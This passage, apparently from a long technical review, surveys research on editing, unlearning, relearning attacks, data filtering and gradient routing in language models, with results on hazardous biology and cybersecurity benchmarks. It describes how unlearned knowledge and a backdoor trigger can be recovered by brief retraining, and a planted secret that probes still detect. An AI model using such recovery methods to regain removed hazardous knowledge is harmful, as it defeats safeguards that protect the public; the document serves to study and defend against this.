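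*EngramEdit* (2026) instead edits a separate memory of short word sequences inside the model. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, though it lost more on one of them, recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing. Repeated editing therefore seems to harm skills largely by changing weights that those skills also use.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

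Ordinary fine-tuning also produces facts that a model can state but can't reason with. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call this the Knowing–Using Gap. They fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on biomedical and academic facts that the models had hardly known. The models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the facts, but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that combined two of them. For example, a model might learn that embryos express a certain protein and that a certain drug targets this protein, but fail to answer which drug targets the proteins that embryos express.

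To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied the vector for the name in the question from one layer of the model to another as it answered. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 per cent. These scores are an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which gave the right answers. Copying a vector adds no new information, so the models already had much of what they needed, but in layers where they couldn't use it for reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying raised accuracy on the biomedical questions from 12 to 50 per cent. Copying an unrelated vector raised it to 19 per cent, and having the model write out its reasoning raised it to 39.

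*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a reply to this work, argues that the models' reasoning is intact and that fine-tuning stores the fact in the wrong form. Suppose someone edits a model to change a woman's citizenship to Japanese. To name her country's head of state, the model must represent "her country" in its middle layers as it would represent Japan. Shi found that after fine-tuning, the model said "Japan" when asked directly, but its representation of "her country" was no closer to its representation of Japan than before.

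Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent "her country" the way it represents "Japan" in a neutral sentence, without training it on two-step questions. The table compares LEGIBLE with plain fine-tuning and LRSD, a remedy from Dai and colleagues that trains a middle layer to match a later one. The models had to answer 213 two-step questions without writing out their reasoning.

| Two-step questions answered correctly, % | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
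|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before editing | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Edited facts, plain fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Edited facts, LRSD | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| Edited facts, LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

LRSD had nearly doubled the accuracy of Qwen models in Dai and colleagues' own experiments. They taught the models unfamiliar facts, whereas Shi changed facts about things the models already knew, so LRSD may work only for teaching unfamiliar facts.

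The LEGIBLE results are good evidence that the edited models kept the skill of combining facts and lacked only a fact in usable form. But the first row suggests that this skill was limited from the start. The models recalled 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second step, yet even with their original knowledge they answered only about half of the two-step questions. Combining facts without written steps is a further ability beyond knowing them. LEGIBLE's edits also had a side effect: the models kept only 46 to 66 per cent of their knowledge of the same kind of fact about other subjects, though they kept less after plain fine-tuning.

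A network's design can also determine whether an edit spreads to answers that depend on the edited fact. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small networks on invented facts and edited the facts one at a time. In plain transformers, the edits succeeded, but at most 3 per cent of the answers to two-step questions changed as they should have, even though the models had answered those questions correctly before. In transformers that consulted a shared memory several times, 71 to 96 per cent of these answers changed correctly.

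### One fact, several abilities

A model may even store the same fact separately for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed two OLMo models through training and tested them on 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If a model stored each fact only once, learning to give a fact in one format should make it available in every other format the model could already handle. In the 7-billion-weight model, this did not happen in 47.9 per cent of 1,031 cases.

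A simpler explanation for some of these failures is that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, as LSJ's test scores also showed. Facts that first appeared in multiple-choice or true-or-false questions were much less likely to carry over to other formats.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Elhelo and colleagues searched four models for small sets of attention and MLP components needed to recall a particular fact in a particular format. In one model, disabling such a set for a country's official language lowered accuracy in the chosen format by 29 to 89 per cent of its original value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. The search favoured sets that affected only one format, so the formats may also share other components.

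Reasoning can make up for some of the loss. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, disabling the components for one format reduced its accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent if it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent if it reasoned first. Disabling the components for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned, which suggests that reasoning draws on several records of the fact.

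These results fit the practicalist view that knowing a fact is a bundle of abilities. Editing can change one fact with little harm to a model's general skills, but reciting the fact, recognising it and drawing conclusions from it are partly separate abilities, and an edit may change only some of them. Likewise, Elhelo and colleagues point out that if a method removes a fact by targeting one kind of question, the model may still give the answer to another kind, or when it reasons before replying.

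## Does unlearning remove facts or hide them?

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, while editing replaces it. Developers do this by training the model further or changing its weights in some other way. They collect a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Many methods quickly reduce the model's score on forget-set questions to chance, but finding out whether the facts have left the weights is much harder.

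### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises it on the forget set, which makes those texts less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so the training can go on until the model writes nonsense on every subject. Gradient difference counters this by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −*L*(forget set) + α *L*(retain set),

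where α sets how much the retained material counts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead weakens the push as the text becomes less probable. If a text is now *r* times as probable as it was in the original model, the push in a simple version is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). It starts at 1 and has fallen to 0.2 by the time the text is a ninth as probable as before.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's activations. The developer chooses a layer and a random vector **u**. On forget-set text, training moves that layer's activation **h** towards *c***u**, where *c* is a fixed number. On retain-set text, it holds **h** close to its original value **h**₀:

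loss = ‖**h** − *c***u**‖² (forget set) + α ‖**h** − **h**₀‖² (retain set).

Gradient ascent makes the text improbable. RMU scrambles the activations at one layer, so the later layers receive a meaningless vector and can't produce the right answer. Neither method's formula measures whether the weights still store a fact, and both objectives can be met while the weights that hold it change little.

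Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), now a standard test of unlearning. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) reports that RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64.3 to 30.4 per cent, and its computer security score from 44.7 to 27.1. Guessing would score 25. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell from 58.4 to 57.5.

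Other tests show wider damage than these scores, which suggest that the model lost the dangerous facts and little else. McKinney and colleagues found that the model tended to write gibberish when a text mentioned viruses or hacking. Their own method, K-FADE, uses K-FAC curvature to protect other abilities. It lowered the WMDP scores about as much as RMU and changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions roughly 40 per cent less, but the model still wrote some gibberish, mostly about cell biology and genetics. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested RMU on Llama 3.1 8B with harmless questions from neighbouring subjects, such as college biology and virology. Accuracy fell by 48 per cent of its original value on WMDP and by 28 per cent on the neighbouring subjects.

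Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, for cases where forgotten and retained material meet. They replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forget set, so that a question about abstract algebra might offer a viral protein as one of its answers. A model unlearned with RMU scored 61.0 per cent on the original questions and 49.7 per cent on the altered ones. A model that had only forgotten what the protein does could still rule it out as an answer to an algebra question. In another test, a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent gave a garbled but recognisable account of Euler's theorem. When the same question was asked alongside one about norovirus, its answer contained nothing about Euler. This resembles result D in the worked example, where the model avoids a subject rather than lacking facts about it.

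### The relearning test

Asking a network better questions can expose hidden knowledge but can't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026) proves this with a simple construction. It starts with a network that never learned a fact and adds the internal features of one that did, connected to the output with weights of zero. The combined network gives the same output as the first on every possible input, but it still contains everything the second learned.

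A relearning test therefore changes the network and observes what returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out the logic. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the training text would have said so, and the trained weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if this difference disappears. In symbols,

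*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the true answer, θ the original weights, *U* the unlearning method, and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test like the one Peng and colleagues ran on random sequences. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, had the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

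The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four collections of multiple-choice questions, each split into five groups of 157. Three covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and WMDP without the questions that test skills or share information with each other. The fourth covered the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. They compared gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and adjusted each so that the model lost at most 5 per cent of its score on retained material.

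They reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For everything learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. Correct guesses inflate this figure a little. If the original model scored 70 per cent and the unlearned one 61.6, the rate would be 88 per cent, but the unlearned model would have kept about 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing. Even allowing for guessing, most of the facts had survived. Even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

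For the birth years, the recovery rate was again high after RMU, but this time it was below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also applied the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birth years, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out ones. A model that knew them would score close to 100 per cent, so complete erasure should give a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts will make unlearning seem more effective than it is.

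Deeb and Roger also built a case in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught the model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83. The test can therefore find facts that unlearning has hidden person by person. It could still miss them if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts would not undo the hiding of others.

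### Relearning from harmless text

A model can also recover forgotten material from text that doesn't contain it. In BLUR, Hu and colleagues trained unlearned models on harmless text and compared their answers with the original model's. They scored each answer by the share of the original answer's words that reappeared in the same order. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books by gradient ascent, training on a text about Harry that didn't answer the questions raised the score from 0.29 to 0.49. General text about wizards raised it only to 0.35, and meaningless filler had no effect. On WMDP, related text raised the score from 0.12 to 0.31, and filler raised it to 0.15.

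The original answers returned only partly, and some of what returned may not be knowledge. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the model's answers were close to gibberish, so any training that restored normal sentences would have raised the overlap with the original answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supports the idea that form matters. In one comparison, using models that had unlearned facts about invented authors, training on text with similar sentence structures soon brought back the forgotten keywords, while training on text about the same topic never did. Since the keywords did return, the models had kept more than grammar.

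In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. With most methods, they shrank less than the negative contributions grew, so the neurons that supported the answer were largely intact, while others now lowered the answer's probability. These products only estimate a neuron's effect, but this evidence for hiding doesn't depend on a relearning test.

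### Which models resist relearning?

Some unlearned models barely recover, for reasons unrelated to erasure. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the same relearning test to versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned WMDP by 11 methods. After RMU, the model regained about 27 percentage points. After three other methods, the models regained almost nothing because they had hardly forgotten anything. After another three, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, the models regained at most about 1 point, but they had lost much of their general ability, and their perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text had risen a hundredfold or more. A low score after relearning therefore suggests erasure only if the model also scored low before relearning and still works on other subjects.

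Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report unlearning that meets both conditions and lasts better. (A relearning attack is the same procedure as a relearning test, carried out by someone who wants the knowledge back.) They found that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, which many texts share, and that standard unlearning mainly changes the model along these. Retraining reverses such changes easily. In a simplified model of the process, the share of a change that retraining undoes is

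1 − *e*^(−*k*σ²*T*),

where σ² is how much the activations vary along the direction, *T* is the amount of retraining, and *k* is a constant. If *kT* is 1, retraining undoes 95 per cent of the change along a direction with σ² = 3, but only 5 per cent where σ² = 0.05.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the shared directions when it computes the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the other directions. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the MLP layers until their outputs on forget-set text no longer resemble the original outputs. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) removes shared directions from the weight updates. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

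| Per cent correct | Computer security, after unlearning | Computer security, after relearning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

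The original model scored 57.6 per cent on computer security and 64.0 on biology. With all three techniques combined, its scores on both stayed fairly close to chance even after relearning, while its MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 64.7 or 64.5.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between scores before and after relearning, but this gap can mislead when methods forget by different amounts. On computer security, the gap was 17.0 points with MLP Breaking and CIR, and 5.7 once they added MCU. But the model without MCU started at 20.2 per cent, which is below chance, so about 5 of its 17 points only brought it back to chance. Adding MCU lowers the WMDP score after relearning by only about 1 to 4 points when the versions compared forgot about equally and differ only in MCU. CIR has a much larger effect. Two versions with MLP Breaking and MCU both scored about 26 per cent on computer security after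 unlearning, but after relearning the one with CIR scored 31.6 per cent and the one without it scored 52.0.

To compare methods at equal forgetting, Yang and colleagues made sure every model scored zero on the forgotten questions before retraining. Their own method, SSIUU, prevents unlearning from strengthening neurons that suppress an answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest to 15 per cent after SSIUU, 18 after NPO, 53 after RMU and 68 after gradient ascent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. SSIUU and NPO clearly did better than RMU and gradient ascent, but the difference between SSIUU and NPO means little, because both models scored below chance and so were still avoiding the right answer.

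A model that had never learned the facts would not systematically avoid the right answer. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with one retrained without the data about a set of invented authors. At equal forgetting, methods designed to restore the model's earlier behaviour produced outputs at a distance of about 0.1 from the retrained model's, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO.

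Even the best results from Xiao and colleagues don't prove that the facts are gone. The directions that MCU changes carry information specific to particular examples. If MCU hides each fact separately, retraining on other facts would not bring it back, a weakness that Deeb and Roger identified in their own test. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes such a case. After an edit suppressed a planted secret, training on background text left the secret's probability below 0.3 per cent. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, still detected the secret perfectly, and one training step on the secret itself brought it back.

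### What fast relearning can prove

A model might also relearn facts quickly because its remaining knowledge helps it learn them. For example, a model that has lost the names of a hundred proteins but still understands biology might relearn them faster than a model trained only on novels, even if its weights held no trace of the names.

Image classifiers can appear to recover knowledge they never had. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), networks retrained from scratch without one class of picture never identified that class. After a relearning procedure, they typically recognised 66 per cent of its pictures when there were 10 classes in all, and 85 per cent when there were 200. Networks trained normally, with the class included, scored 98 and 88 per cent. The retrained networks had no knowledge of the class to recover, so they must have used what they knew about other pictures.

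Comparing an unlearned network with one that never saw the data can give mixed results. *UNO* (2025) gave a relearning test to image generators that had unlearned one kind of image. Generators of handwritten digits regained less of that kind than a generator that had never seen it learned, while generators of celebrities' faces regained more. Slow relearning also doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks suppressed some rules of an invented grammar during fine-tuning. They later relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a new network learned them, but they relearned the lowest level more slowly because training first had to undo the suppression.

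One way to separate storage from general skill is to test facts that the retraining omits and that nobody could infer, such as the birth years of invented people. Retraining a model on some of these birth years won't reveal the others. Tests of real facts are harder to interpret. A model that has lost its biology facts could still use general knowledge to eliminate wrong answers on WMDP, and retraining might restore its willingness to do so. Deeb and Roger had no model that was never taught their real facts, so some of the recovery on WMDP and MMLU could have come from elimination. This explanation is weaker for the dates of events, because knowing some history is rarely enough to work out the exact year.

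A second control is a model that had the same general training but was never taught the information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers with a hidden trigger, a mark that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. After they edited a single layer, the trigger rarely worked, but one to ten steps of further training brought it back. In the same test, the trigger's success rate stayed near zero in a network that had never learned it. Both networks were trained to recognise ordinary pictures, so general skill can't explain the difference. Probes also detected the trigger in the edited network's earlier layers.

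A third control would be invented facts of the same kind, like the unfamiliar plays used with the amnesic actor AB. If a model relearned its old facts after unlearning no faster than it learned the invented ones, its relearning speed would reflect only general skill.

Comparison with a model that was never taught the material is even more important for skills than for facts, because practice on some multiplications also teaches a model to do others. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result in a similar experiment in which the models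 forgot multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

Since the models behaved the same before relearning, the extra speed must have come from traces of the earlier training in the weights. The experiment can't show whether these traces were specific knowledge, such as Korean words, or a general readiness to learn the language. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants to prevent relearning, but it does matter for determining whether the facts are gone. Only a test on facts left out of the relearning data can show which explanation is right.

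Lee and colleagues also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggests that unlearning could be made to last by suppressing the knowledge with an ordinary method and then training a new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new network learns to do what the old one does but mostly doesn't pick up the suppressed knowledge. In tests with gradient difference, RMU and a third method, distilled models relearned far more slowly than models that had undergone unlearning alone, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never learned the material.

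The drawback is that this requires training a network from scratch. UNDO, a variant that needs less compute, damages the suppressed model's weights with random noise and then repairs the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model that was never taught the material, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. On WMDP, with the pretrained model Gemma 2 2B, UNDO also slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by about 5 per cent, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

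## Can a model be trained without a subject's facts and keep its other abilities?

Unlearning has to remove knowledge that training has already spread through the weights. Data filtering avoids this by leaving chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In practice, developers choose what to leave out by subject, such as virology or medicine. But a model learns a subject's methods and habits of reasoning from the same text as its facts. Filtering out that text therefore removes both the facts and the skills that the model could have learned only from that subject, while the model can still learn whatever also appears in other subjects.

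### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To find this text, they had a language model extract technical terms from the research papers behind the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. They flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8 per cent of all documents.

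The stricter version dropped every flagged document. The milder version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. In the last 50 billion, which included more scientific text, a second model checked the flagged documents and put back those that seemed harmless. Even when the researchers used this check throughout training, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second shows the model each option separately and compares the probability it assigns to each. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either version.

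| Per cent correct | No filter | Strict filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Most plausible continuation | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

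The filtered models performed close to chance when the options were scored separately, but kept at least half of the original model's lead over chance when the options were shown together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, and one of their failed experiments supports this. They rewrote the withheld papers to make the biology wrong and added them to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary helped them rule out poor options.

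The other scores hardly fell. Some of these tests measure skills, such as predicting the last word of a passage, but MMLU mostly measures knowledge of facts. The filtered models kept their facts about history and law as well as their reading ability. They could also answer the biothreat questions well when given a passage that contained the answer, as in result A of the worked example.

The ignorance also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the withheld papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but didn't improve the filtered models' scores, presumably because those models had no hidden facts to recover.

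Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. In two other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies, which don't depend on such knowledge. If so, filtering should also remove skills that only a few documents teach, but not skills like finding the slope of a line, which Ruis and colleagues traced to many documents.

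### Leaving out single words

Most documents mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the documents in a collection of educational web pages contained no medical words. When they used a classifier to pick out the medical documents, only about half of the tokens in them were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards useful text and still leaves many medical passages in.

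They built a classifier that judges each token instead. They labelled its training examples using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

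Rathi and Radford used these labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never reads it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, aiming to remove medical knowledge and keep biology. They drew the boundary mainly to match existing medical exams, so "medicine" included virology and human physiology but not psychiatry or public health.

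They report the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀,

where *C* is the compute spent on training the filtered model, and *C*₀ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore have matched the token-filtered one on medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute.

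The difference in predictions is smaller than these figures suggest, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10 per cent, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 17 per cent higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50 per cent higher. The larger figure also seems to rest on extrapolation, since training the largest model took only about 900 times as much compute as training the smallest. The exact number is less informative than the trend, which is that the slowdown grew with every increase in model size.

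The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

The filtered models' written answers were often fluent but absurd. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning. It wrote about temperatures below freezing when asked how to tell a cold from Covid. It could still write in the style of an advice article, which it could learn from text on other subjects, but it lacked the medical content. Another model graded the answers, and it rated the token-filtered models' at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's, and about three or four times lower for coherence.

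The test scores can't show whether the models lost only medical facts. A licensing question that describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis requires both facts and practice in diagnosis, and the filter withheld text that teaches either. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem with their classifier. It identifies text related to medical knowledge, which may differ from the text that makes a model better at medicine. Sindlinger and colleagues found, for example, that a model may learn a fact partly from sentences that don't state it.

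A model trained without medical facts could be hard to control when users ask about medicine, so Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

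Rathi and Radford think that token filtering makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Probes of their smallest models support this. Token filtering hardly affected how well a probe could distinguish medical text from other text, but made the probe much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that a model can recognise a subject without having learned much about it.

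### When the labels are wrong

No classifier finds every relevant passage. Even Rathi and Radford's best one disagreed with about 11 per cent of the labels they tested it against. They found that deliberately flipping even a few of its decisions made filtering much less effective. Leaving the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered also made filtering about ten times less effective.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing any training text that seems even slightly likely to be about the subject. Rathi and Radford found that this removed medical knowledge more thoroughly. Larger models could still learn other subjects from the remaining text, though their overall performance suffered.

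Filtering can remove many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien's classifier was set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights can learn from it. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the subject and deletes that part after training. Shilov and colleagues tested a version called SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), which reserves one of the 32 attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) in each block and a few of the MLP's units.

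| Training text | Weights used to make predictions | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | General weights only | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule keeps the subject out of the general weights. The second trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the developer will later set to zero. The third accounts for doubtful labels, and it applied to most of the text in the experiments.

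Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved some of the weights for Spanish. In one test they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage into the general weights was therefore equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text. With filtering, the leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns freely from every passage the filter misses.

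The researchers attribute the low leakage to absorption, in which unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the reserved weights once labelled Spanish has made those weights good at Spanish. Measurements of the training updates partly confirm this. Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, but its updates to the general weights were almost as large as those from English text. Since little Spanish remained after the deletion, those updates must have taught the model something other than Spanish, or partly cancelled out.

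The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. Shilov and colleagues reserved weights for articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. For comparison, they trained one model without these articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology than either comparison model. Biology also appears in articles about other subjects, and absorption can divert some of it into the reserved weights.

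SGTM needed about 5 per cent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. The researchers had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as with the stricter filter, before it did as well in biology as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

### One model with several removable subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each subject to every MLP layer. With four subjects, a layer's output is

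core(**h**) + *m*₁ *E*₁(**h**) + *m*₂ *E*₂(**h**) + *m*₃ *E*₃(**h**) + *m*₄ *E*₄(**h**),

where **h** is the layer's input, each *E* is a module, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology, it uses the general weights and the virology module. This training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, about half the time in the experiment with real scientific text. Updating the general weights more often makes the model better at virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove. Training on general text always updates the general weights. It sometimes also turns on and updates a random module, so that the model works well whichever modules are present.

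The attention weights remain part of the general network, which suits a method for removing facts because Peng and colleagues found that MLP weights hold most of what a model memorises. But a module can also learn skills. One of the modules Roland and colleagues trained was for writing code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language.

The compute ratio measures performance and is roughly the inverse of a compute slowdown. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text about a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

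The first of their three experiments used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the topics, such as encounters with aliens, had their own modules. The compute ratio for removed topics averaged 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering, while the average for topics the model was meant to keep was about 0.95 with both. A model that had never seen a story about aliens could still predict one fairly well, because such stories share most of their words with other children's stories.

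In the second experiment, they trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. With accurate labels, deleting GRAM's modules removed subjects about as well as filtering did. Filtering required a separate training run for each of the five versions they compared, but a single GRAM model can provide 16 versions because each of its four modules can be switched on or off. Turning on the other three modules didn't change the model's performance in virology, even though it had never trained with all four active.

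GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers discarded half of the labels. For filtering, they treated unlabelled text as general text, and the models' average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. For GRAM, they trained on unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the ratio was 0.60 after they deleted the modules. Absorption could again explain the difference, though Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of text repeatedly, such as informal discussions of virology. If it missed all of those discussions, the module might not learn to absorb them.

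When no labels were missing, a simpler method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model only on general text, then added a small set of removable weights for each subject and trained only those weights. But switching on several sets at once made the model worse. With half the labels missing, this method did no better than filtering.

The third experiment compared seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models without a subject fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which any text can teach, while large ones gain more from specialised text. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

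Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add in their summary that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its cybersecurity module might therefore predict text about hacking better than a small model trained on everything.

All three experiments measured only how well the models predict the next word. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether a model without its Lisp module could still write a working Lisp program, or learn to write one from a manual. Some dangerous abilities may depend on the same knowledge as harmless ones. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, from Anthropic, calls this a deeper problem for both filtering and GRAM, and notes that Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its products.

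### Filtering material that states no facts

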